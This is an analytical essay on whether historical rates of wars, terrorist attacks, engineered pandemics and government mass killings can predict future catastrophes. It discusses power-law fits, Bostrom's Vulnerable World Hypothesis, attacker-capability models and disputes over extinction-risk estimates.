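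The twentieth century's better records show a real decline in famines, but not clearly in wars. Steinhardt counts nine famines on the longer list in the first half of the century and one in the second. If each of the ten had been equally likely to fall in either half, the chance of one or none in the second half would be about 1% (11/1,024). For major wars the counts are five and one, and the same calculation gives 11% (7/64). Steinhardt thinks American dominance probably reduced the number of wars, but six wars are too few to confirm it.

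### Attacks on the scale of 11 September 2001

Small groups carry out attacks far more often than states start wars, so the data on their attacks are much better. Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, asked whether the attack on New York on 11 September 2001 was an outlier. They used a database of 13,274 deadly terrorist attacks worldwide from 1968 to 2007. The New York attack killed 2,749 people by their figure, and the next largest, a set of truck bombs in Sinjar, Iraq, killed about 500.

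They removed the New York attack so it could not influence the answer. Then they drew 13,273 attacks at random from the rest, allowing repeats, and fitted a curve to the larger ones. They used the curve to calculate the chance that at least one attack would kill 2,749 people or more. They repeated this 10,000 times to see how much the answer depended on which attacks were in the data, and averaged the results.

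A simple version of the calculation starts with the 994 attacks in the database that killed at least ten people, for which the best estimate of α is 2.4. The expected share of these that kill at least 2,749 people is (2,749/10)^(−1.4), or about 1 in 2,600. The expected number of such attacks among the 994 is therefore 0.38, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.38), or 32%.

The full method gave a 30% or 35% chance under a power law, depending on how Clauset and Woodard chose the minimum attack size. Two other heavy-tailed curves fitted the data about as well and gave 19% and 11%. The published range of 11% to 35% covers these four estimates, and their 90% intervals run from 6% to 67%. A second database, with a broader definition of terrorism, gave 53%. All these estimates are far too high for the attack to be considered a freak event. When Clauset and Woodard separated the attacks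 by weapon, the chance of a chemical or biological attack on this scale was only about 2%, because such attacks were rare at every size.

In this case only the spread of sizes was steady. The number of deadly attacks rose from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, mainly because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, while the share that killed at least ten people stayed near 8%. The forecast for 2012–2021 therefore depended on the number of attacks. The chance of another attack as deadly as the one on New York in 2001 was 19% to 46% with 2,000 attacks a year, and 4% to 12% with 400. No single terrorist attack in those ten years killed as many people, which is consistent with either forecast. If the spread of sizes really is stable, anything that prevents ordinary attacks also prevents some catastrophic ones.

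Clauset and Woodard also point out that their data already reflect past policing, because the database includes only attacks that went ahead. Their estimates therefore apply to a world with roughly the safeguards of 1968 to 2007 and would be too low if those safeguards lapsed.

Critics in *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014) objected to forecasting from history alone. They noted that a forecast made this way in 1864 would have predicted no murders of American presidents over the next 40 years, since none had yet occurred. Assassins killed three, starting with Lincoln in 1865. The critics also cited research in which terrorist attacks cluster, with each attack raising the chance of others soon after. Clustering makes the number of attacks in any one decade harder to predict than it would be under a Poisson process.

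The fitted curve is also much less reliable far beyond the data. To illustrate this, titotal extended the curve to human extinction in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* and got a probability of 3 in a billion over 50 years.

### Steady numbers or steady risk per person

Much of the dispute with Pinker is about whether to adjust for population. Clauset uses raw counts of wars and battle deaths and finds no trend, while Pinker divides deaths by world population. Clauset notes that population has grown so fast that dividing by it almost always produces a decline, even if wars themselves haven't changed. He also objects that Pinker's method treats every person on earth as adding equally to every war, as if doubling Canada's population would make a war in Yemen deadlier. But Pinker's measure is the right one for someone who wants to know their own chance of dying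 in a war.

The choice also affects Steinhardt's count, which uses shares of humanity. One per cent of humanity was about 18 million people in 1914 and is about 82 million today. If the distribution of war deaths in absolute numbers has not changed, with α at 1.53, wars that kill at least 82 million people are only 45% as common as wars that kill at least 18 million (because (82/18)^(−0.53) is 0.45). The rate of wars that kill at least 1% of humanity would then have more than halved since 1914, even if control had not improved. This figure is rough because Clauset's α comes from battle deaths, while Steinhardt also counts civilians.

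The main weakness of the steady-rate view is that nobody has a good explanation for it. Clauset calls the apparent stability of war "a profound mystery", because the number of states, the world's population and the technology of war have all changed enormously since 1823. He raises the possibility that it is a coincidence. Europe became more peaceful after 1945 while wars became more common in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia, and the two changes may have roughly cancelled out. If so, the rate could start to rise or fall as soon as either change stopped.

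## The view that new technology makes past rates too low

A steady rate of failures is reassuring only if each failure does about as much damage as before. When the police missed Timothy McVeigh's plot, his truck bomb killed 168 people. If he could have built a nuclear weapon as easily, the same failure might have led to hundreds of thousands of deaths. On this view, the historical record may accurately reflect how often control fails but understate how often a failure will end in catastrophe.

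Some invented numbers show how large the effect could be. Suppose police miss one serious plot every five years on average, or ten in 50 years. If one in a thousand of the resulting attacks kills a million people or more, the average number of such disasters in 50 years is 0.01, and the chance of at least one is about 1%. If better weapons raise that share to one in ten while police miss plots at the same rate, the average rises to 1 and the chance to 63%.

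### The urn of inventions

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) is the best-known statement of this view. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back, because nobody can un-invent a technology. Bostrom thinks nobody has drawn a black ball yet because of luck rather than careful policy.

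Bostrom's main thought experiment, "easy nukes", begins with Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Real nuclear bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make, but Bostrom imagines that Szilard had found a way to cause a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. Szilard could not have kept the secret for long, because he would have had to explain the danger to persuade his colleagues to stop publishing, and other scientists would eventually have made the same discovery. The government could have closed every physics department, but some of the excluded students would have worked out why. It could have confiscated glass and batteries, but people would have hidden some. Even in Bostrom's optimistic version, extortionists, nihilists and people who are just curious destroy many cities.

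Before the research was done, nobody could have known that nuclear bombs would be hard to build. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen calculates that electricity with the energy of a one-kilotonne explosion would cost only about $50,000. The main obstacle to building a nuclear weapon is therefore the fissile material rather than the cost of energy, and the next powerful weapon may have no such obstacle. Nielsen uses "recipes for ruin" to mean simple, immensely destructive methods that anyone could carry out and that governments could hardly control.

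Bostrom's hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, he proposes that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- States cannot watch people closely enough to stop virtually every individual or small group from carrying out a serious crime.
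- No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People's motives vary widely, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today, or a fall of more than half in global output for over a decade. The deadliest war since 1500, the fall of the Ming dynasty, killed 4.7% of the world's population by Steinhardt's figures. The hypothesis concerns events worse than any war in that period, so a rate drawn from those wars can't confirm or refute it. Bostrom leaves open whether it is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

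### Four types of vulnerability

Bostrom sorts the ways in which a technology could have this effect by who would do the damage and why.

| Type | Bostrom's example | Who does the damage | Deliberate mass killing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Easy nukes | A few people with very unusual motives, once many people have the means | Yes |
| 2a | A nuclear first strike that is safe for the attacker | Powerful states with ordinary motives | Yes |
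| 2b | Far worse global warming | A great many people, each doing slight damage | No |
| 0 | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet | Scientists who believe that it is safe | No |

Type 0 is the least familiar. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might set the atmosphere on fire, and his colleagues correctly calculated that it would not. But in 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo bomb test to yield 6 megatons, and it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute. Bostrom suggests we were lucky that the mistake was in the Castle Bravo calculation and not the one about the atmosphere.

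Only Types 1 and 2a involve the deliberate killing that police, treaties and deterrence are meant to prevent. A Type 1 technology would make national breakdowns deadlier, because a small group could cause destruction that once required a state. A Type 2a technology would make global breakdowns more likely. By the mid-1960s both superpowers could have retaliated after a surprise attack, partly because neither could find the other's missile submarines. Bostrom imagines a world in which submarines were easy to track and missile launches were hard to detect. Each government would then have had a strong reason to strike first in a crisis, even if its leaders were no more aggressive. If a new technology had that effect, the rate of great wars since 1823, however steady, would be too low an estimate for the future.

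Whether a technology counts as Type 1 depends on how easy it is to use and how much harm each use does. Bostrom imagines a small nuclear bomb that takes five semi-skilled people a year to build. Most cities would probably survive in that world. If the same effort could produce a biological agent that kills billions, he thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years, because only one group would have to succeed.

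### Willing people and available tools

Émile Torres, a philosopher who studies human extinction, argues that researchers have studied the tools that could cause a catastrophe much more closely than the agents who might use them. Torres proposes asking who would press a doomsday button if they had one. Records of past attacks give little help with that question because they leave out people who wished to kill but had no means of doing so.

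Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. One in a million is about 8,200 people today. Suppose that these people are as likely as anyone else to have the means for an attack, that those who have the means each make one attempt per decade, and that police stop 90% of attempts. If s is the share of people who have the means, the yearly rate of successful attacks is 8,200 × s × 0.1 × 0.1. Only s varies in the table, except in the last column, which gives the share of attempts that police would have to stop to keep the 50-year risk at 4%.

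| Share of people with the means | Willing people with the means | Successful attacks per year | Chance of at least one in 50 years | Attempts police must stop to keep the risk at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.08 | 0.0008 | 4% | 90% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.8 | 0.008 | 34% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 | 0.08 | 98% | 99.9% |

Each tenfold rise in access multiplies the rate of successful attacks by ten, although people are no more violent and the police are no less effective. A planner who used the rate measured in the first row to predict the rate in the second would underestimate it by a factor of ten. The last column shows why Bostrom turns to much stronger policing and global governance.

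The rise in access could be much larger than tenfold. In an interview quoted in the critical blog post *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13: Ord on biorisk)*, the philosopher Toby Ord said that as biotechnology spreads, the pool of people that could include someone with omnicidal tendencies grows "thousands or millions of times larger". The risk would grow in proportion to the pool only if the people gaining access were as capable and as likely to attack as those who already had it.

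In this example, halving the number of willing people would halve the rate of attacks. But Bostrom estimates that it would cut the total risk of devastation from Type 1 technologies by only 5% to 10%, because nobody knows how many attackers a new weapon would require. Suppose there are enough willing people for any weapon that needs between one and 1,000 attackers, and that the number needed is equally likely to fall between 1 and 10, 10 and 100, or 100 and 1,000. Halving the number of willing people removes only the weapons that need between 500 and 1,000 attackers, which is 0.3 of one tenfold step out of three, or 10%. If the range covers six tenfold steps, the reduction is 5%.

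### How many steps an attacker has to complete

Access to a weapon is usually a matter of degree, because an attacker has to complete several stages and may fail at any of them. Sandberg and Nelson (2020) modeled this for biological attacks in *Who Should We Fear More*, to find out whether the greater risk comes from the many people with few resources or the few actors with great power.

Their model assumes that power follows a power law, so weak actors vastly outnumber strong ones. An attack takes N independent steps, and the chance of success at each step rises with the actor's power along an S-shaped curve. If x is the actor's power and x₀ is the power that gives an even chance at one step, the curve is

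p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(x − x₀)))

The chance of completing every step is p(x)^N. Multiplying this by the number of actors with power x gives the expected number of successes if each actor tries once.

This example illustrates the model with invented numbers for three classes of attacker: 10,000 individuals with power 1, 370 groups with power 3 and 10 states with power 10. The number of actors is inversely proportional to the cube of their power. If x₀ is 3, an individual has a 12% chance at each step, a group 50% and a state 99.9%.

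| Number of steps | Successes by individuals | Successes by groups | Successes by states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0004 | 1.4 | 9.9 |
| 6 | 0.03 | 5.8 | 9.9 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 23 | 10 |
| 2 | 142 | 93 | 10 |
| 1 | 1,192 | 185 | 10 |

With six steps, states account for 63% of the successes, although they are a tiny fraction of the attackers. With two steps, states account for 4% and individuals for 58%, and total successes are about 15 times as high. *Who Should We Fear More* reaches a similar general result. If a biological attack happens, the culprit is probably a powerful actor, but weaker actors can quickly become the more likely culprits as the number of steps falls.

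This could also explain why nobody has found the trend that Hanson asked for, a steady rise in the harm done by small groups. When the number of steps falls from eight to six, the individuals' expected successes rise seventyfold, but only from 0.0004 to 0.03, so there would probably still be no attack to record. Past data on lone attackers could look flat until shortly before the danger became obvious. They would also look flat if the danger were not growing, so the lack of a trend can't settle the dispute.

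Sandberg and Nelson also found that when steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one largely determines who can succeed. Suppose 10,000 people each have a 99% chance at each of five steps and a 1 in 10,000 chance at the sixth. About one of them would succeed. Making the five easy steps certain would barely change that number, but making the sixth as easy as the others would raise it to more than 9,400. A planner therefore needs to know which step stopped past attackers and whether a new tool makes that step easier.

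How dangerous a piece of knowledge is also depends on who has it. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (2018) points out that some biological information would be hazardous if a rogue state had it but harmless if a potential bioterrorist did. In a passage that Al Mauroni quotes in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, Nelson and Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, argue that a focus on lone terrorists leaves states and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined". This fits the model, in which states are the main danger as long as an attack takes many steps.

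### Incompetent attackers

Critics reply that people who want to kill at random are rarely able to carry out a complex project. *Dual-Use Research and Technological Diffusion* (2011) argues that materials, published methods and even expertise may not be enough to make a sophisticated biological weapon. Success also depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice and cannot easily write down, and on the experience an institution builds up. The paper cites interviews about a published virology experiment that even specialists who knew the methods found very hard to repeat.

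*How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* accepts that bioterrorism has been rare and weak, but attributes this mostly to the limits of the available technology. On this view, many people and groups would try to cause a catastrophe if they had the means. Incompetence lowers the risk but doesn't stop it from rising as access spreads. If willing people were only a tenth as likely as others to have the means, every attack rate in the access table would fall to a tenth, but a tenfold rise in access would cancel that reduction. A tool that demands less skill could also narrow the gap between willing people and others.

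Montague's *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology* (2023) makes a more specific version of the objection. It argues that one step towards a new biological agent with global effects is tens of thousands or even tens of millions of times harder than the steps before it, and that neither better biotechnology nor AI makes it easier. If so, only well-resourced actors who set out to do harm could succeed. Montague presents this as a correction of Sandberg and Nelson. Their main result is that powerful actors dominate the risk, and their point about the hardest step supports him, but he describes them as finding that weak actors pose most of the danger.

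Montague's argument is theoretical. He says empirical data on these capabilities are lacking, so his figures for the difficulty of the hardest step are judgements. If he is right about that step, spreading the other skills to millions more people would change the risk very little. But past rates could become far too low within a few years if new tools do make that step easier.

### Better defences

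New technology also helps defenders. Montague expects advances in biotechnology to make it easier to respond to an outbreak as well as to cause one. Nielsen writes that the existence of his recipes for ruin depends on the state of the world as well as on the laws of physics. For example, whether a pathogen can cause a pandemic depends partly on how much immunity people already have. Bostrom agrees that a period of vulnerability can end, if protection against a weapon becomes affordable or people lose the ability to make it.

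The risk stays level, though, only if defences improve at least as fast as access spreads and are in place before someone attacks. Bostrom doubts that this will always be possible. Nuclear weapons have existed since 1945, and he suggests that we may never have adequate technology to protect cities from them. Even where a defence is possible, a gap of a few years between weapon and defence could allow a catastrophe. Planners who rely on past rates are most likely to misjudge the risk during such gaps.

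### The clean record so far

Steinhardt's observation that no technology has by itself caused a catastrophe on this scale is evidence against the hypothesis. Its strength depends on how many inventions could plausibly have been black balls. Even if there have been 1,000, which is a generous count, the rule of three implies that the chance of any one of them turning out black could still have been as high as 0.3%. At that rate, the chance of at least one black ball among the next 100 such inventions would be 26%. But the record would be just as clean if the urn contained no black balls, so it can't establish Bostrom's claim that people have been lucky. He needs a separate reason to think that the danger was real, and he offers the easy nukes scenario as one.

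Nielsen disputes the argument that if an easy method of mass destruction existed, someone would have stumbled on it by now. He replies that only a minute fraction of the possible arrangements of matter arise by chance, while people who understand the science can search for the dangerous ones directly. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere, covered in grains of magnesium with a thin protective coating. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire, but once they understood enough chemistry, one of them could start a fire that spread across the surface. Their long history without fires would therefore be no guide to what happened after they learned the chemistry. The example shows only that such a world is possible. Nielsen also describes an opposite "Friendly World Hypothesis", on which capabilities of this kind are extremely unlikely to appear, and he sees a continuum of possible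 worlds between the two.

Warnings that dangerous tools would soon reach amateurs have a poor record. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (2014) quotes a 2003 article that said the home molecular laboratory was "not far off", and a 2008 article that described a scenario in which people of average intelligence create new organisms in their garages. The paper treats the idea that amateur biology could equip bioterrorists as a myth. These warnings are good evidence that forecasters underestimate how long a technology takes to spread, but weaker evidence that dangerous tools will never reach amateurs, because in Sandberg and Nelson's model a single hard step can hold back weak attackers for decades while all the other steps become easier.

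## The view that history gives no usable rate

A sceptic would say that history gives no single rate to adjust for today, because every rate depends on which events someone chose to count, and the worst outcomes have no past cases. On this view, nobody can tell whether past rates are too high for today, as Pinker thinks, or too low, as Bostrom fears, or whether Clauset is right to find no sign that they have changed.

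### Choosing what to count

One can get quite different rates from the twentieth century alone:

| What one counts, 1901–2000 | Number | Rate per year | Chance of at least one in 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| World wars | 2 | 2% | 63% |
| Wars between great powers | 3 to 5 | 3% to 5% | 78% to 92% |
| Wars in which a state used poison gas after treaties banned it | 5 | 5% | 92% |
| Genocides, on a short list | 6 | 6% | 95% |

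Each number depends on further choices about what to count. The great-power wars are the two world wars and Korea, but a historian could add the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 and the Soviet–Japanese border battles of 1939. The gas wars include Japan's war in China, although Japan had signed the 1925 ban without ratifying it. The genocides are those of the Herero and Nama, the Armenians, Europe's Jews, and the victims in Cambodia, Rwanda and Srebrenica. Many scholars would list more. The Early Warning Project counts mass killings whether or not the killers intended to destroy a whole group, and it finds about two new ones a year, over 30 times the table's rate for genocides.

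A planner who cares only about world wars still has to choose a reference class. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller argued that world wars have no special cause. In an article from the Mershon Center, a security institute at Ohio State University, he described them as fairly ordinary wars that grew because leaders did not want to stop fighting. If so, the right class is all wars between states. According to the magazine Nautilus, Clauset's data include 95 of these between 1823 and 2003, or about one every two years. Braumoeller estimated that about one war in 100 will kill as many soldiers as the First World War. Together, these figures give a rate of 0.5% a year and a 22% chance of such a war over 50 years, about a third of the 63% in the table.

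The wider class has far more cases, but using it means assuming that every war is equally able to grow. Stephen Clare, who studies great-power conflict, objected that he would worry much more about a border clash between China and India than about one between Belize and Guatemala.

The trend depends on other choices besides whether to adjust for population. The Mershon Center's *An End to War?* reports Braumoeller's finding that states' use of force rose steadily after the First World War. The number of states rose too, so more pairs of them could clash. When Braumoeller divided by the number of pairs likely to fight, he found no clear trend since 1800. His data also leave out much of the early nineteenth-century world. They include only 23 states in 1816, because a state had to have senior diplomatic ties with Britain and France to qualify, while a dataset with looser rules has 135.

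### A war that kills everyone

Estimates differ most for a war that causes human extinction. Clare put the chance at about 1% by 2100, or 0.0124% a year. Vasco Grilo, who writes about catastrophic risks, put it at 6.36 × 10^(−14) a year, or once in about 16 trillion years, and repeats that figure in a discussion of the paper *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. Clare's estimate is about two billion times as high, although both started from much the same records of past wars.

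Clare began with Braumoeller's power law, under which any one war has a 3 in 10,000 chance of killing eight billion soldiers. He doubled that chance because wars also kill civilians. If a new war keeps starting every two years, about 38 will start between 2023 and 2099, and the chance that at least one kills everyone is 2.3%. Clare gave this scenario a weight of 35%. He gave the other 65% to a scenario in which peace has become more durable, with wars 80% rarer and half as likely to grow that large, which lowers the chance to 0.23%. The weighted average is 0.95%.

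Grilo analyzed years instead of wars. For each year from 1816 to 2014, he calculated soldiers' deaths as a share of world population and assumed that equally many civilians died. He kept the worst tenth of the years, fitted 111 kinds of curve to them, and took the median estimate from the 100 that fitted best. He later repeated the analysis in *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* with data from 1400 to 2000 that include civilian deaths.

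| Estimate | Yearly chance of extinction through war |
|---|---|
| Clare | 1 in 8,100 |
| Grilo, 1816–2014, power law only | 1 in 8,200 |
| Grilo, 1816–2014, generalised Pareto curve | 0 |
| Grilo, 1816–2014, median of 100 curves | 1 in 16 trillion |
| Grilo, 1816–2014, mean of the same 100 curves | 1 in 760 |
| Grilo, 1400–2000, power law only | 0 after rounding |
| Grilo, 1400–2000, generalised Pareto curve | 1 in 2,900 |

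Grilo's power law, fitted to years instead of wars, gives nearly the same answer as Clare's, but changing the type of curve changes the answer enormously. A generalised Pareto curve can bend downwards and reach zero at some maximum size, which a power law never does, yet both can fit the known wars well. In *After the Hemoclysm*, Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel found that a power law and a log-normal curve fitted the sizes of interstate wars about equally well, and that a third curve fitted better than either. On Grilo's assumptions, the worst year in his first dataset killed 0.3% of humanity. Extinction is over 300 times larger, and no observation shows which way the curve goes in between.

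The rest of the gap comes from how Grilo combined the curves. He preferred the median because a few extreme curves can dominate a mean. Ryan Greenblatt replied that a mean is appropriate when the data can't show which curve is right. Greenblatt's approach follows the rules of probability, because the overall chance of extinction is the sum, over all the curves, of the probability that a curve is right multiplied by the chance of extinction it implies. If the power law has even a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, it alone contributes a risk of 1 in 8 million a year. Getting down to Grilo's figure would require giving the power law less than a 1 in 1.9 billion chance of being right, and 20 bad years can't justify that much confidence.

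But Grilo is right that the simple mean is also a poor guide. It gives every curve the same weight, so the answer depends on which curves his software happened to include. He also has a good argument against using the power law for the very largest wars. Under it, a war that kills 800 million people is as likely to reach eight billion deaths as a war that kills eight billion is to reach 80 billion, which is impossible. But we can't tell from the data whether the curve fails well before eight billion deaths or only just after.

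Of the two main curves, the one that had implied no risk now implied the higher risk with the longer dataset, and Grilo decided to trust neither. He fitted power laws to smaller and smaller sets of the worst years, and the estimate fell from about 1 in 8,000 a year with the worst 48% of years to 1 in 110 billion with the worst 32 years. He thought 32 years was a large enough sample, but many of them probably belong to a single war, because his worst years fall in the first half of the seventeenth century, during the Thirty Years' War.

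Those years rank worst only because Grilo corrected for missing records. Without the correction, the worst years are those of the world wars. For the correction, he relied on figures from Peter Brecke, who compiled the data and called the figures "not much better than a wild-assed guess". Clare conceded that his own estimate was too high but thought Grilo's was far too low. Clauset, who commented on Grilo's first draft, told him that such calculations were fun but weren't science.

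### Why more data may not help

These problems also affect estimates based on terrorist attacks, even though there are thousands of attacks and few large wars. Clauset and Woodard's curve fits attacks that differ in size by a factor of about 1,000, but titotal had to extend it by a further factor of 10 million to reach human extinction. If the curve bent down slightly, titotal's estimate of 3 in a billion over 50 years would be at least 1,000 times too high. Grilo's estimate for terrorism, 4.35 × 10^(−15) a year, is about 14,000 times lower than titotal's annual rate.

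titotal adds that the power law's exponent, α, varied between 1.5 and 3 over the period. When α is 1.5, attacks become about three times rarer with each tenfold increase in size. When α is 3, they become 100 times rarer. Over seven tenfold steps, the first gives a reduction of about 3,000 and the second a reduction of 100 trillion.

Adding more attacks of the same kind to the database would not solve the problem. Nearly all the deaths in it came from guns, bombs and similar weapons. Because a pathogen copies itself, unlike these weapons, the number of people it kills depends on how it spreads and how governments respond. An analyst could learn almost nothing about either from even a complete record of truck bomb deaths.

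Estimates of asteroid risk don't have this problem, because they come from counting asteroids. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) reports that astronomers have found the paths of 95% of asteroids more than a kilometre wide, and that the chance of one that size hitting Earth in the next century is about 1 in 120,000. Deaths from past impacts could never have given that figure. Nobody can survey future attackers and their weapons in the same way.

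Without a usable rate, people often rely on their own judgement, which is easily swayed by the form of the question. titotal cites a survey in which 912 American college graduates gave a median 5% chance of human extinction by 2100. In a follow-up, the researchers first gave examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million, so at least one of the two estimates must be very wrong.

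Breaking a forecast into steps doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by assuming he had a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages. But a candidate who survives one stage is more likely to survive the next. The estimate of the rate of mass harm by small groups, which multiplies three factors, has the same weakness. If all three were off tenfold in the same direction, the estimate would be off 1,000-fold.

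### Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord estimates a 1 in 30 chance that an engineered pandemic will cause an existential catastrophe within a century. He uses "existential catastrophe" to mean human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation. In *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad searched Ord's chapter on pandemics for evidence supporting this estimate.

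Thorstad argues that sceptics also accept the facts Ord cites. Ord describes laboratory leaks, but Thorstad points out that a thousand-page report for the US government on risky virus research modelled at most 80 million deaths, about 1% of humanity. Ord also describes the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed 9,000 scientists. Thorstad cites an expert's assessment that the programme never produced a weapon that would have changed the outcome of a battle. Ord then asks what will happen when people like the members of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with sarin in 1995, are able to start a pandemic. Thorstad replies that this question assumes such people will get the means, and that Ord needs to argue for that assumption.

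Thorstad also denies that Aum wanted to destroy humanity. ÓhÉigeartaigh says the group wanted to kill everyone except its own few thousand members. If ÓhÉigeartaigh is right, this part of Thorstad's objection makes little practical difference.

A reader of Thorstad's post replied that amateur biology in 2085 may be much more dangerous than today's, and that nobody can have empirical evidence about 2085 yet. This is a good reason not to treat the lack of evidence as proof of safety, but it doesn't support an estimate of 1 in 30 over one of 1 in 3,000. Others who have studied the question put the risk far lower. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a 2017 paper in which Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie rated the likelihood of extinction from an engineered pathogen "extremely low", though they didn't rule it out. Thorstad has shown that Ord's figure is a personal judgement, which planners shouldn't treat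 as a measured rate, but he hasn't shown that the risk is small.

### When a rough rate is enough

Sceptics still have to decide how much to spend on safeguards, and any choice implies a view of the risk. Suppose a safeguard costs $100 million a year and halves the yearly chance of a world war that would kill 50 million people. If we value each life at $1 million, the war would be a $50 trillion loss, and the safeguard is worth buying if the yearly chance of war is above 1 in 250,000. A government that accepts these figures but declines the safeguard is acting as if the chance were lower, even if it has never made an estimate.

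The uncertainty matters only if it could change the decision. The interval for world wars is wide, at 0.2% to 5.7% a year, but even its lower limit is 500 times higher than this threshold. For a war that kills all 8.2 billion people, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 1 in 41 million. Clare's estimate is far above that and Grilo's is far below it, so together they don't settle whether to buy the safeguard.

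History can also rule out some extreme rates. A few of the curves in Grilo's second analysis implied a 5% yearly chance of extinction through war. At that rate, the chance of surviving from 1400 to 2000 would have been about 1 in 28 trillion. Survival alone is weaker evidence than it seems, because anyone looking back will find that humanity survived. But such a high rate should also have produced wars that killed a large share of humanity and left survivors to record them. No war since 1500 has killed 10% of humanity within a decade. This argument works less well for an engineered pathogen, which might either fail or kill nearly everyone.

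Rates for frequent events are much more reliable. With two events, the upper limit of the 95% interval is about 30 times the lower, but with 20 it is only 2.5 times. Most of the criticism therefore doesn't apply to the rate at which governments begin mass killings, as long as the definition stays fixed. The same is true of the rates of known treaty breaches and known attempts by small groups, although secrecy makes both of them minimums. The rate of world wars can be given only as a wide range. The historical record can't support yearly probabilities of extinction through war or terrorism, or any single figure for a pandemic that kills billions. Expert forecasts of engineered epidemics may still help planners compare dangers, but they are opinions that past frequencies can't confirm.

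## How often governments have become mass killers

Governments have committed mass killings often enough to estimate a meaningful rate, and no other kind of national breakdown has killed as many people. Estimates range from about one mass killing every two years to two a year, mainly because researchers count different things.

### The worst atrocities since 1800

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (David Althaus and colleagues, 2026) lists 116 events since 1800 in which intentional mass violence killed more than 100,000 people. By its estimate, these events killed 266 million people in total. The ten deadliest account for 181 million of the deaths (68%), and the other 106 killed an average of about 800,000 people each.

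There are 226 years from 1800 to the end of 2025, so the rate is 0.51 a year, or about one event every two years. With this many events, chance matters little, and the 95% interval runs only from 0.42 to 0.62 a year. The bigger problem is that the list mixes very different kinds of event. The ten worst include:

| Event | Kind of killing | How Althaus and colleagues count it |
|---|---|---|
| Second World War | War between states, with genocide and massacres | As three separate events |
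| First World War | War between states | As one event |
| Taiping rebellion, China | Civil war | Including deaths from hunger and disease, about half the total |
| Dungan revolt, China | Civil war | Including deaths from hunger and disease, with a very uncertain total |
| Congo Free State under Leopold II | Forced labour and killing in a king's private colony | Including deaths from hunger and disease |
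| Soviet Union under Stalin | Government killing people under its rule | Including the Ukrainian famine of 1932–33 |
| China under Mao | Government killing people under its rule | Excluding the famine of 1959–1961 |

Leopold, Stalin and Mao killed people already under their control, as Hitler did in the Holocaust. But the First World War was a failure between states, and in the two Chinese civil wars rebels did some of the killing. The rate of one event every two years therefore covers almost every kind of mass violence and overstates how often governments have killed this many of the people they rule.

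The rate also depends heavily on the smaller events. Events that killed more than 500,000 people account for 253 million of the 266 million deaths. The other 13 million deaths must come from at least 26 events, since none of these killed more than 500,000. Raising the threshold to 500,000 would lower the rate by more than a fifth but remove only 5% of the deaths.

The share of deaths attributed to democracies depends partly on which famines are counted. Althaus and colleagues include the Ukrainian famine because they think Stalin deliberately made it worse. They exclude Mao's famine, which killed about 30 million people, and the famines in British India, which killed 25 to 30 million, because they see no intention to starve people. By their count, democracies caused less than 3% of deaths in the larger events. Adding Mao's famine and the Indian famines, and holding Britain's elected governments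 responsible for those in India, would raise the share to about 10%.

Authoritarian governments, which concentrate power but leave people some private freedom, caused 30% of the deaths. Totalitarian governments, which also try to control what people believe and how they live, caused 60%. The difference is even larger per year of rule, because few governments have been totalitarian. Hitler, Stalin and Mao ruled for only about 68 years between them. But the comparison is partly circular, since historians call governments totalitarian partly because they use terror.

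A count by type of government can also leave out foreign help. In 1965–66, the Indonesian army and its allies killed at least 500,000 suspected communists. American officials encouraged the army and gave it names of communists.

Althaus and colleagues attribute 69% of the deaths to fanatics, whom they define as people who are certain they are right, divide humanity into good and evil, and will use any means. They consider fanaticism a major cause of eight of the ten worst events. The exceptions are Leopold's Congo, where the main motive was greed, and the First World War. If they adjusted for world population, the Napoleonic Wars would probably enter the top ten and lower the number of events attributed largely to fanaticism from eight to seven.

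A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that the Mongols killed on a vast scale simply to build an empire. On this view, the powerful would kill just as many people without an ideology, and the real danger is a large imbalance of power. Althaus and colleagues replied that the United States was overwhelmingly dominant from about 1990 to 2015, a fairly peaceful period, so it matters what the powerful want.

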